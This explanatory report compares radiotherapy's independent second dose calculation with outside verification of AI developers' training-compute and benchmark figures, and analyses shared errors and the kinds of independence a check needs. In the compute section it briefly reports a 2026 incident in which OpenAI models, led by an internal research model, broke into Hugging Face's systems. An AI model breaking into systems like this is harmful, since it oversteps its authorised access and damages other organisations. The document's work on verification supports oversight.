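# The independent second check of radiotherapy doses as a model for verifying AI developers' compute and benchmark figures

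## Background: a radiation dose, a compute figure and a benchmark score

Radiotherapy treats cancer with high doses of radiation, most often X-rays from a machine called a linear accelerator. Before the first treatment, software calculates how the machine must run to deliver the dose the doctor ordered. A second qualified person then repeats the calculation, usually with separate software. This is a second check, in which someone who did not produce a reported figure recalculates it only to confirm it.

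Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also report figures that other people rely on, including the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's scores on standard tests. Several governments now attach legal duties to the amount of computation. Developers cite test scores when they launch a model or argue that it is safe to launch. Often only the developer has calculated these figures. The question is whether an outside checker, meaning a person or body outside the organisation that reported the figure, can recalculate them as a second physicist recalculates a dose.

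### The dose and the monitor unit

Treatment starts with a prescription, in which the oncologist sets the total dose, the number of sessions (called fractions) that will deliver it, and the arrangement of the beams. Dose is measured in grays (Gy), and one gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue. X-rays strong enough to destroy a tumour also damage the healthy tissue around it, so an overdose can injure or kill the patient. An underdose leaves tumour cells alive but still exposes healthy tissue to radiation, which limits how much doctors can safely add later.

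The treatment planning system is software that converts a prescription in grays into machine settings and calculates the dose the patient will receive. The number of monitor units (MU) is the setting that determines how much radiation a beam delivers. A monitor inside the accelerator counts the units as the beam runs, and the beam stops when the count reaches the number that staff have set. If that number is wrong, the patient receives the wrong dose even if the machine works perfectly.

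For simple treatments, staff can do the calculation by hand. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* sets out one such calculation, for a patient with bone marrow cancer at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in September 2015. The oncologist prescribed 20 Gy to the neck in five fractions, through two equal beams, one from each side. The target lay 5.5 cm below the skin, where a beam retains 82.6% of its surface dose. Together the two beams gave the target 1.652 times the surface dose of one, so each had to deliver 20 ÷ 1.652 = 12.1 Gy at the skin, or 2.42 Gy per fraction. The accelerator delivered 0.00983 Gy per MU, so the correct setting was about 246 MU for each beam in each session, but the staff set 493.

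### Training compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them in response to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP but measures the rate of computation rather than the total.

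Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and can therefore perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). The developer multiplies that figure by the number of chips, so a total of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s running at peak speed for a week. Real runs fall short of peak speed, so the developer also needs the utilisation, the share of the peak that the run achieved. The other common method calculates compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, assess both methods for the European Commission.

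Heim and Koessler found no standard way to measure training compute, and it is not settled which operations the figure should include. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Models are also trained after the main run, for example by fine-tuning on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to leave this later training out, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much computation as the main run. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Lawmakers in the European Union and California chose to count the later training.

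### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. *MedPhysBench* (2026), for instance, tests how well language models do medical physics calculations and find errors in them.

To produce a score, the developer gives the model the tasks, collects its answers and marks them. The model usually runs inside a scaffold of prompts, tools and code, which may let it run a program or try again after a failure. The same model can score quite differently with a different scaffold. The developer normally picks the scaffold, runs the test on its own machines and publishes the result in a launch announcement or a system card, the document that describes a model and its tests.

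### What depends on the figures

Lawmakers chose training compute because it is one of the few things about a model that a developer can measure easily and estimate before training begins. It also roughly tracks capability. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk but recommend it as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. One advantage they list is that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing power, could verify it.

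The European Union has two compute thresholds. For the first, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources they used, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Open-source providers can be exempt under certain conditions.

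The European Union's AI Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk here means harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, for example through public health or security. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, and may argue in the notice that the model lacks high impact capabilities. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

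These duties began on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The Commission can now impose fines, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. A summary on an AI Act website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute lists delays for high-risk systems, a new ban on certain sexual imagery and lighter paperwork for smaller firms, but no change to the compute thresholds.

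California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the legal database AGORA reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and regularly send the same office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The sections that list these duties do not require anyone to disclose the compute figure, and each developer works out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

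New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Illinois has also enacted a transparency law for the most advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws. A 2023 federal executive order required companies to notify the government of models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

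Published accounts disagree on how many models exceed California's threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says none do and places the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites outside analysts who estimate that a few models exceed it, and the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three. Different dates of writing are unlikely to explain a disagreement this large. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes more than three years to grow even a hundredfold.

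Benchmark scores have a looser legal role. Article 51 lists benchmarks among the criteria for judging whether a model has high impact capabilities, so a score could bring a model under the stricter EU rules even if its compute is below 10^25 FLOP. In California, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. A developer gains commercially from a high coding score, but can release a model more easily if it scores low on a test of help with biological weapons. An outside checker therefore has to look for errors in both directions, much as a physicist does with dose.

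### Arithmetic, inputs and completeness

Proposals for outside checking are older than these laws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) suggested giving auditors secure access to developers' private information, since developers who report on themselves have weak incentives to be accurate, and drew on auditing in other industries for lessons. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a law under which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies gain the power to verify it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and the law directs it to aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

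*MedPhysBench* is a close precedent for the comparison with radiotherapy. Physicists measure a linear accelerator's beam before it treats anyone and tie its output to a calibration laboratory's standard, and the paper's authors tested their benchmark "in the same spirit". For every program that calculated reference answers, they produced a second one without reading the original's solving code. This exposed five questions that allowed more than one defensible method, and they rewrote all five. But the authors acknowledge that both sets of programs followed the same written specification, including its formulas. A wrong formula there would have produced the same wrong answer twice. This is a shared error, a mistake that affects both the original calculation and the check, so that the two agree and are both wrong.

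Agreement between two calculations can therefore show less than it seems to. A check may establish that the arithmetic is right, that the inputs are true, or that the records are complete, meaning nothing relevant is missing. Establishing one of these is not evidence for the others.

In Edinburgh, the planner divided the 20 Gy by 0.826, forgetting to double the percentage for two beams, and so doubled the dose. A second planner, who worked separately but by the same method, reported making the same mistake. The hospital then ran specialist software that calculated the MU from the prescription, and its answer had to be within 2.5% of the manual one. Physicists call this limit an action level, and someone must investigate any larger disagreement. The software correctly gave about half the planners' figure, but the staff believed that it handled this kind of treatment badly, so they looked for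 the fault there. At some point the dose per beam in the software changed from 200 to 400 hundredths of a gray; investigators could not establish who changed it. From this false input the software correctly calculated 488 MU, which differed from the planners' 493 by 1%, and the treatment went ahead.

A false input can also harm many people over a long time. Riverside Methodist Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, treated patients with cobalt-60, a radioactive source that weakens with age. The physicist tracked its strength as a straight line on logarithmic graph paper, which is correct for radioactive decay. When the line reached the edge of the sheet, the physicist continued it on ordinary paper, where a straight line falls too fast. The graph then showed the source as weaker than it was, so patients were exposed for too long. According to the medical physicist Howard Amols, at least 10 people died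 and 78 were seriously injured. Recalculating a treatment time from the same graph would have given the same wrong result.

A compute figure can be wrong in the same ways. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 50,000 A100 chips at full speed for one week. That comes to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's higher threshold, and an outside checker can confirm the multiplication in a minute. But if the developer really used 60,000 chips, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and it should have notified the Commission. Or the report's numbers could all be correct but leave out a later fine-tuning run of 10^24 FLOP, which would also put the total over the threshold.

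The arithmetic for a benchmark score is little more than counting the right answers. The inputs are the answers, which must come from the named model with the stated scaffold. The reported result is incomplete if the developer ran the test five times and published only the best score.

Completeness is the hardest of these to check, because the checker has to find what nobody has declared. Erben and colleagues discuss undeclared training runs as well as declared ones, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing the declared total with all the computation a data centre's chips could have done. Sometimes the missing item is a whole model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's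 own technical report, a research model kept for internal use played the largest confirmed role. Andrš argues that the EU's rules may cover such models too, but an unreleased model has no launch announcement and no public score to recalculate.

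## How the second dose calculation is done and what it catches

The second check comes after a planner has arranged the beams, the treatment planning system has calculated the dose and the monitor units, and the oncologist has approved the result. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. While preparing the plan report, the planner has to press a button that sends the plan's settings to a second dose program. A physicist then goes through a checklist of 26 items. Only two of them concern the second calculation. Its result must be close enough to the plan's, and someone must have signed it. Other items cover, for instance, whether the planner used the right scan and whether the plan treats the correct side of the body.

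Physicists call the whole process a plan review or plan check. Recalculating the dose is a small part of it, but the names are easy to confuse, and most published detection rates are for the full review rather than the recalculation alone.

### One beam, worked through

To recalculate a simple beam, the physicist copies its description from the plan, including the dose it should contribute, the X-ray energy, the size of the opening the X-rays pass through (the field), the depth of the target below the skin and any device in the beam. The physicist looks up the accelerator's behaviour separately, in tables or the second program's own data files, which give the dose per monitor unit and how it changes with field size and depth. Physicists have measured these values beforehand, mostly in a tank of water.

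The calculation starts from the calibrated output, which is the dose per monitor unit under fixed reference conditions, commonly a field of 10 cm by 10 cm. A real beam differs from the reference beam, so the physicist multiplies the output by a correction factor for each difference. Dividing the prescribed dose by the product gives the machine setting:

MU = D ÷ (O × F × T × W)

D is the dose in grays that this beam should deliver to the target in one session, and O is the calibrated output in grays per MU. F corrects for field size, because a larger field scatters more radiation towards the target and raises the dose slightly. T corrects for depth, since the tissue in front of the target absorbs part of the beam. W corrects for a beam modifier such as a wedge, a sloping piece of metal that weakens one side of the beam more than the other. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine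 (AAPM) published the full version of the formula in the report of its Task Group 71. It includes further factors, such as one for the distance from the radiation source.

In an example with invented numbers, a beam should deliver 1.20 Gy through a wedge to a target 10 cm deep. The calibrated output is 0.0100 Gy per MU, the field-size factor 1.02, the depth factor 0.80 and the wedge factor 0.70. Their product is 0.005712 Gy per MU at the target, so the beam needs 1.20 ÷ 0.005712, or 210 MU. The treatment planning system had calculated 214 MU. The two results differ by 1.9%, so the beam passes if the clinic's action level for such a beam is 3%.

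Suppose the planner forgot to enter the wedge that the treatment instructions call for. The planning system would have calculated about 147 MU. With the wedge in place, that setting delivers only 0.84 Gy, 30% less than the oncologist prescribed. The second calculation still gives 210 MU, so the gap is obvious. But the check catches the error only if the physicist gets the wedge information from the treatment instructions. A physicist who copies the beam's description from the faulty plan will also get 147 MU.

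### Why the two results no longer match exactly

When planners calculated doses by hand, a second person repeated the calculation with the same numbers and look-up tables, so any difference beyond rounding meant that one of them had made a mistake. Treatment planning systems do calculations that nobody can repeat by hand. They build a three-dimensional model of the patient from a CT scan and calculate the dose throughout it. Some use convolution/superposition, which works out where the X-rays give up energy and how that energy then spreads. Others use Monte Carlo simulation, which follows the random paths of a very large number of particles.

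In 2011 the AAPM's Task Group 114 reconsidered the purpose of the second check for conventional beams, but not for intensity-modulated ones. The group kept the check but accepted that it often uses a simpler model of the patient and a simpler algorithm than the original calculation. It concluded that physicists can no longer expect exact or nearly exact agreement and need guidance on how much disagreement is reasonable.

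The invented beam shows how such a disagreement can arise. Suppose that 4 of the 10 cm in front of the target are lung, with 0.3 times the density of water. The X-rays then pass through only as much matter as in 7.2 cm of water. If the depth factor for 7.2 cm is 0.88, the correct setting is 191 MU. A check that treats the whole patient as water still gives 210 MU, about 10% more, even though its arithmetic is correct. The physicist can remove most of the gap by entering 7.2 cm as the depth. Some of it usually remains because a simple formula does not track scattered radiation, which travels further in lung than in denser tissue.

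Newer checking software narrows the gap by modelling the patient too. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such program, RadCalc, works at the University Hospital in Würzburg, Germany. RadCalc imports the CT images from the treatment planning system, along with the organ outlines and any tissue densities the planner set by hand. It then calculates the dose in three dimensions by Monte Carlo simulation, whereas the hospital's planning system uses a convolution method. The company that sells RadCalc built its model of the accelerator's beam from measurements the hospital supplied. Wegener and colleagues say that a hospital should ideally collect these measurements separately from the ones used for the planning system, because otherwise the check cannot reveal mislabelled or wrongly entered beam data. This kind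 of check is also less independent of the plan, since it takes far more data from it than a physicist with a printed table did.

### Action levels and what follows a disagreement

Task Group 114 suggests action levels of about 2% to 5%. The levels are tightest for large, simple fields when the two programs use similar algorithms. They are loosest for small fields and for beams that cross low-density tissue such as lung, especially when the algorithms differ. These figures are guidelines, and each clinic sets its own levels. They need to be high enough that staff don't spend their time on harmless differences between algorithms, but low enough to catch real errors.

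The group wants the check finished before the patient's first session. An error found on the tenth day of treatment has already affected nine or ten doses. Staff can lower the remaining doses after an overdose, but they cannot undo the radiation already delivered.

If the results differ by more than the action level, the physicist first looks for a simple cause, such as a mistyped depth or a wedge included in only one of the calculations. If there is none, the physicist considers whether the patient's anatomy or the simpler algorithm could explain both the size and the direction of the difference. Ignoring lung, for example, makes the check's figure too high by an amount the physicist can estimate, as shown above. It could not explain a figure half the planner's, the size of disagreement that the Edinburgh staff attributed to a weakness in their software. If no explanation fits, the physicist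 can measure the beam in a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient and holds detectors.

Task Group 114 treats the check as one part of the quality assurance for a treatment. A recalculation takes the prescription as given, so if 12 Gy were prescribed by mistake instead of 1.2 Gy, it would confirm a setting for 12 Gy. Other checks have to catch that error and confirm that the scan belongs to the right patient, that the oncologist outlined the tumour correctly and that the accelerator will deliver the beam as planned.

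To show that the check is still worth doing, the group cites several accidents. In Panama in 2000, staff at the National Oncology Institute entered the shielding blocks for some treatments in a way that the planning software accepted but handled incorrectly. It calculated treatment times about twice the correct length, and 28 patients received overdoses. At a hospital in Épinal, France, in 2004–05, staff treated prostate patients with a "dynamic" wedge, an effect the accelerator creates by moving a metal jaw across the beam. For some of these patients, planners had calculated the monitor units for a solid wedge, which absorbs radiation and therefore needs a higher setting, so the patients received too much. In both places, a second calculation based on the treatment staff were actually going to give would have produced a much lower figure. The group also cites a fatal overdose in 2006.

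### Intensity-modulated treatment

The formula works for a beam with one fixed opening. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), dozens of thin metal leaves move in and out of the beam, so some parts of the field receive much more radiation than others. In volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), the machine also rotates around the patient while the leaves move. A point in the tumour may be in the open beam for a third of the time and behind a leaf for the rest. The second program therefore has to add up the dose from many small openings, and a slight error in the modelled position of the leaves can noticeably change the result.

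*Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, 2021) sets out the AAPM's recommendations for these treatments. It recommends that a clinic commission the second program, which means testing it against known data before relying on it, and retest it periodically. It also recommends action levels for agreement between the two programs. The AAPM had also asked the group for advice on practical choices such as how many points in the patient to compare, where to put them and how to allow for differences in tissue density. The group presents the second calculation as one part of a larger quality assurance programme, as Task Group 114 did for simpler beams.

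Practice was uneven when the group began its work. It surveyed AAPM members in 2012, and the results also appear in the published file of Mechalakos, Dieterich and colleagues (2021), *Electronic charting of radiation therapy planning and treatment*. More than half of users compared the dose at a single point, and only 6% compared it in three dimensions. The most common limit for IMRT was 5%, which 51% of respondents used. For VMAT, the most common answer was that the clinic had no specified limit (34%), and about 31% of respondents did not use checking software for VMAT plans. The group warns that practice has changed since the survey, partly because three-dimensional software has spread.

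Some clinics now combine several limits. The checklist Xia and colleagues published requires the second program to agree with the plan within 5%, 3 MU and 0.03 Gy. A percentage alone is awkward for very small beams, since 5% of 20 MU is only 1 MU.

A clinic can also check an IMRT plan by delivering it to a phantom and measuring the dose. This tests the accelerator as well as the calculation, but it takes staff and machine time. Task Group 219 says such measurements can miss unacceptable plans, and cites studies in which the measurements detected only 5% of the errors.

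### How many errors recalculation catches

To test recalculation directly, Wegener and colleagues took 30 VMAT plans that the hospital had used to treat head and neck cancer and made 30 faulty versions. In some, they manually set the density of the wrong region, or moved the line that removes the treatment couch from the scan so that it cut off part of the patient's body. In others, they calculated the dose for the wrong type of beam. Eleven versions had subtler faults in the planning system's model of the accelerator, about as large as those that could arise if physicists measured small fields with an unsuitable detector. Each fault changed at least one important dose, to the tumour or to a healthy organ, by 2% or more.

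The researchers then compared three tests. One was the gamma test, a standard way of comparing two dose distributions. For each point, the software searches the neighbourhood in the other distribution for the best match, and scores each candidate as

√((distance ÷ 2 mm)² + (dose difference ÷ 2%)²)

The point passes if its lowest score is 1 or less. A small difference in dose can therefore pass, and so can a larger one if the right dose lies a millimetre away. The plan passes if enough of its points do, in this case 89.6%. Another test used the same recalculated dose but compared only the doses to the tumour regions, and flagged the plan if any of them differed by more than 1.5%. For comparison, the researchers measured the plans in a phantom and applied the gamma test to the measurements.

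| Test | Faulty plans caught (of 30) | Sound plans flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, gamma test | 14 | 1 |
| Recalculation, doses to the tumour regions | 26 | 9 |
| Phantom measurement, gamma test | 23 | 9 |

The same recalculation thus caught fewer than half of the faulty plans or nearly nine in ten, depending on how the physicist compared the results. One plan with a faulty beam model passed the gamma test, with 94.3% of its points in agreement, although the recalculated dose to a salivary gland differed from the planned dose by 16.3%. The gamma test counts every point equally, so thousands of points that agree can hide a large error in a small organ.

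The phantom and the recalculation missed different faults. The four faults that the recalculation's tumour-dose test missed were all errors in the beam model that affected small fields and the edges of the beam. The phantom missed some of these too, but it also missed errors in tissue density, because physicists recalculate a plan for the phantom before measuring it, which removes the patient's densities from the calculation. In one plan, a density error shifted a tumour dose by up to 46.3%, and the phantom measurement still passed. Wegener and colleagues recommend combining the methods.

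These results probably overstate how well all three tests work. The researchers chose the pass marks that best separated these 60 plans, and marks chosen this way usually do less well on new plans. They then tried the marks on seven more plans, each with a planted error. The tumour-dose test missed one of the seven errors, the phantom test missed three, and the gamma test on the recalculated dose missed five. The researchers left out faults in the accelerator itself, because no recalculation could detect them.

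False alarms matter more in a clinic than in this experiment, where half the plans were faulty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one plan in 100 has an error of this kind. Among 10,000 plans, the tumour-dose test would catch about 87 of the 100 faulty ones and flag 2,970 of the 9,900 sound ones. Physicists would have to investigate about 35 alarms for every real error it caught. The clinic will soon raise its action level, or its staff will get used to explaining alarms away.

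### How many errors the plan review catches

The best-known detection rates come from studies of the whole plan review. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported between 2007 and 2010. None had harmed a patient, but the researchers judged that 292 could have been serious, and they assessed which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63% of these, and no other single check reached 50%. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97%, and adding more did not help.

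The 63% is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers would find in practice, since they do not notice everything within the scope of the review.

In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined what reviewers had actually found, using one institution's records of near misses, meaning errors that reached no patient or did no harm. Of the potentially serious ones, 356 arose before the plan review. The review caught or could have caught 180 of these (51%). Only 125 of the 180 went through a review, presumably because staff had already noticed the rest, and the reviewers caught 47 of those 125 (38%).

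Records of this kind omit errors that nobody discovered, which would make the true detection rate lower. They may also omit mistakes that physicists quickly fixed and didn't report, which would make it higher. Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, used similar records from a department in New York State and found that detection rates varied widely with the type of error. In their final plan checks, physicists caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body but only 10 of 32 with wrong beam settings. Radiation therapists, who operate the machine, caught many of the missed errors in their own check before treatment.

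Planting errors avoids the problem of missing records, because the researchers know what is there to find. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, put 17 errors into six mock patient charts and had eight physicists review them as they would normal plans. The physicists caught 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%), including 92% of the cases in which the planned dose differed from the prescribed one. No one noticed that a plan used the wrong CT scan, though few reviews tested that error and the confidence interval for its detection rate runs up to 39%. Missing it is worrying because a second dose calculation would normally start from the same scan and agree with the plan.

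Later papers have mixed these figures up. Xia and colleagues credit Ford's study with 67%, which is the result of Gopan's simulation. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, correctly give Ford's figure as 63% but describe it as the share of errors that reviews detect, when it is the share that reviews could have detected. Reviews actually caught 38% of errors in one hospital's records and 67% in a simulation where the physicists knew they were being studied. All three figures are for plan review, so none of them measures how often recalculation detects errors.

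Checklists and software seem to help physicists catch errors. Nealon and colleagues gave eight physicists ten automatically generated plans each, half of them with planted errors, and the physicists caught 27 of the 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 35 of 40 (88%). Part of the gain may come from practice, since the same people did both rounds. Even errors in the dose can be hard to see. Without the checklist, only a quarter of the physicists noticed a plan whose dose was scaled too high or too low, far below the 92% that Gopan and colleagues found for a mismatch between planned and prescribed dose.

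At the Cleveland Clinic, Xia and colleagues wrote a program that checks for common planning mistakes while the planner is still working. Errors that therapists later reported fell from 3.4% of plans before its introduction to 1.5% afterwards, and the rate of serious errors and near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. The clinic was also standardising its documents over those years, so the program may not account for the whole decrease. Some of its rules came from experience, such as a check on units that the team added after a planner accidentally changed the units of a density setting.

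People can still make errors when treatment planning is automated. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, studied a prototype that automatically outlines the organs and plans the whole treatment for prostate cancer. A person still has to type in the prescription and the margin, the extra rim of tissue around the tumour area that staff treat in case the patient moves or lies slightly differently. The standard instructions called for 60 Gy to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. The researchers made 20 plans and entered wrong values in five: a dose of 66 Gy, a margin of 3 mm on all sides, or both. Five physicists then reviewed the plans without knowing the study's purpose. They had the standard instructions but did not see the form on which the wrong values had been typed.

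Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. The sample is tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about the number of wrong prescriptions, with three in its results but two in its list of plans.

The physicists did much worse at checking the margins. Two did not check them and missed every error. The other three found all four wrong margins but also objected to many correct ones. The paper's percentages imply that they wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. An objection from the physicist who flagged 14 was almost no evidence that a margin was wrong. Two of the three had measured the margins by hand on the screen, which is hard to do for a curved shape in three dimensions. The third had recreated the margins in a different planning system, which draws them slightly differently.

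The researchers tried to make the errors easier to spot. In half of the plans, they put the words "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" into the name of the target region, but the physicists did no better on these. Adding a reference outline 5 mm around the tumour area did not help either. All five reviewers worked at one hospital and looked only at prostate plans, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

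A second dose calculation would have passed the plans with wrong margins, because their arithmetic was right. The plans met the required doses for the target that the wrong margin had produced. For the correct target, the median dose that reached at least 98% of the prostate region fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy, so the treatment was too weak at the edges. Court and colleagues are now changing the software so that each hospital's usual margins appear by default and anyone who alters them immediately sees a warning.

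## What makes a check independent

A check repeats any error it takes from the original calculation, such as a wrong margin, so its value depends on what the two calculations share. Two people working in separate rooms can still use the same table, formula or prescription sheet, so calling a check "independent" means little without specifying what it is independent of.

### Five kinds of independence

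Independence of person means that someone other than the original planner does the check. This helps because people overlook their own mistakes. A planner who has misread a depth of 5.5 cm as 6.5 cm may well do so again. The benefit shrinks if the checker sees the first answer before starting, or if the planner and checker each rely on the other to be careful. A junior checker may also hesitate to contradict a senior colleague.

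A check is independent in method when the second calculation reaches the result by a different route, such as another formula or algorithm. Having a different person do the calculation does not guarantee this. For example, the two sets of answer programs behind *MedPhysBench* followed the same written formulas. The two ways of calculating training compute do differ in method. An architecture-based estimate starts from the model's size and its training data, while a hardware-based estimate starts from the chips and how long they ran.

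Independence of reference data concerns the figures that stay the same from patient to patient, such as the accelerator's dose per monitor unit. The physicist's graph at Riverside was reference data, and a second person who used it would also have calculated the wrong dose. The equivalent for a compute figure is the chip's peak speed, which anyone can look up in the manufacturer's specifications.

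Independence of case inputs concerns the figures that describe one treatment, such as the prescribed dose, the depth of the target and whether there is a wedge in the beam. Errors in these figures spread differently from errors in reference data. A wrong depth normally harms one patient, while a wrong output figure affects everyone treated on that machine until somebody corrects it. The case inputs for a compute figure include how many chips the developer used and for how long, which an outsider cannot look up.

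Independence of interest means that the checker gains nothing from a particular answer and does not depend on anyone who does. It can exist without the other four. A regulator with no stake in the result who only repeats the multiplications in the developer's spreadsheet has independence of interest, but not of method or inputs. A consultant hired by the developer might use separate software and their own good data but still settle every doubtful assumption in the developer's favour.

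### What Task Group 114 requires

For conventional beams, Task Group 114 asks that a different person do the check, using a different program and separate data files. However, the two data files may be based on the same beam measurements, and the physicist may transfer the plan's settings to the second program electronically if someone then verifies them.

Both concessions have practical reasons, since measuring a beam twice takes up time on the accelerator and people who retype a plan make typing errors. But each concession lets certain errors through. Separate files can expose a figure entered wrongly in one of them, but not a mistake in the measurements behind both, such as the one in Exeter in 1988, when physicists miscalibrated a radiation source. Wegener and colleagues are stricter on this point and advise measuring the beam separately for the checking software.

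Electronic transfer copies a wrong setting as accurately as a right one, so protecting the patient depends on the verification afterwards. As with the forgotten wedge, the physicist has to compare the settings with the treatment instructions, because comparing them with the plan would show only that the computer had copied them correctly.

The group does not require a checker from outside the hospital, and the second physicist usually works in the same department as the planner. This is reasonable where nobody gains from a wrong dose. Staff may be in a hurry or reluctant to embarrass a colleague, but they all want the patient to receive what the oncologist prescribed. But an AI developer whose model's training compute is just above 10^25 FLOP would avoid legal duties if the figure were slightly lower. Radiotherapy's rules offer little guidance on that problem, because hospitals can largely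 assume good intentions in the routine second check.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error varies from one attempt to the next, as when someone presses 7 instead of 4 or reads the wrong row of a table. A systematic error has a lasting cause, such as a wrong table or a flawed formula, so it recurs whenever anyone does the calculation.

Suppose two planners each make a random slip on one plan in 100. If their slips are unrelated, both will slip on the same plan about once in 10,000 plans, and even then they will rarely get the same wrong number. Comparing their answers therefore exposes almost every slip. But if both use the same table and it is wrong, they will get the same wrong number every time, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error. Adding a third or fourth person who uses that table would make everyone more confident in the result without making the error any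 easier to find.

ISMP Canada, an organisation that works to prevent medication errors, makes a similar distinction. It calls errors that arise in one person's mind endogenous, and expects two checkers to make them independently. Errors that come from the task itself, or from poorly displayed numbers and decimal places, are exogenous, and both checkers will probably make them. ISMP Canada concludes that double checks work best against endogenous errors.

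Many real errors fall somewhere in between. A badly laid out form does not make everyone go wrong, but it makes the same slip more likely for everyone who uses it. A simple formula can allow for this:

undetected rate = q[c + (1 − c)m]

Here q is the share of original calculations that contain an error, c is the share of those errors that the check repeats (the shared fraction), and m is the chance that the check misses an error it does not repeat. All the shared errors get through, and each of the others, a fraction 1 − c, gets through with probability m.

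Suppose 1% of 10,000 plans contain an error, and a checker misses 5% of the errors that the check does not share. If the check shares none of the errors, 5 of the 100 faulty plans get through, or 0.05% of all plans. If it shares a fifth of them, those 20 get through and so do 5% of the other 80, for a total of 24, or 0.24%. Almost five times as many errors go undetected in the second case, although the checker is equally careful in both.

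Making the checker more careful would hardly help. Out of 100 errors, a perfect checker who still shared a fifth of them would let 20 through instead of 24. Adding another check that shared the same errors and missed 5% of the rest would also leave about 20. Adding a different kind of check that shared none of the errors would leave about one, if it also missed 5% and its misses were unrelated to the first checker's.

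The 5% is an illustration, and perhaps a generous one. It matches a figure for medication from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, whose *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* says that an independent double check can reduce an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. The US health research agency AHRQ summarises a randomised trial in which pairs of nurses checking medicines in a simulated care scenario found more errors than nurses checking alone, but still missed many. In Gopan's simulation of plan review, the physicists missed a third of the planted errors. If m were that high, 33 faulty plans would get through with no shared errors and about 46 with a fifth shared. That is 40% more, whereas at 5% sharing lets through almost five times as many, so independence matters most when the check is otherwise good.

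Good values for c are hard to find, even though engineers who study human error in nuclear power plants have used the same formula for more than 40 years. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from a 1983 handbook. It calculates how likely a second action is to fail once the first has failed, using five levels of dependence between them. The table applies those levels to the example above, with m at 5%.

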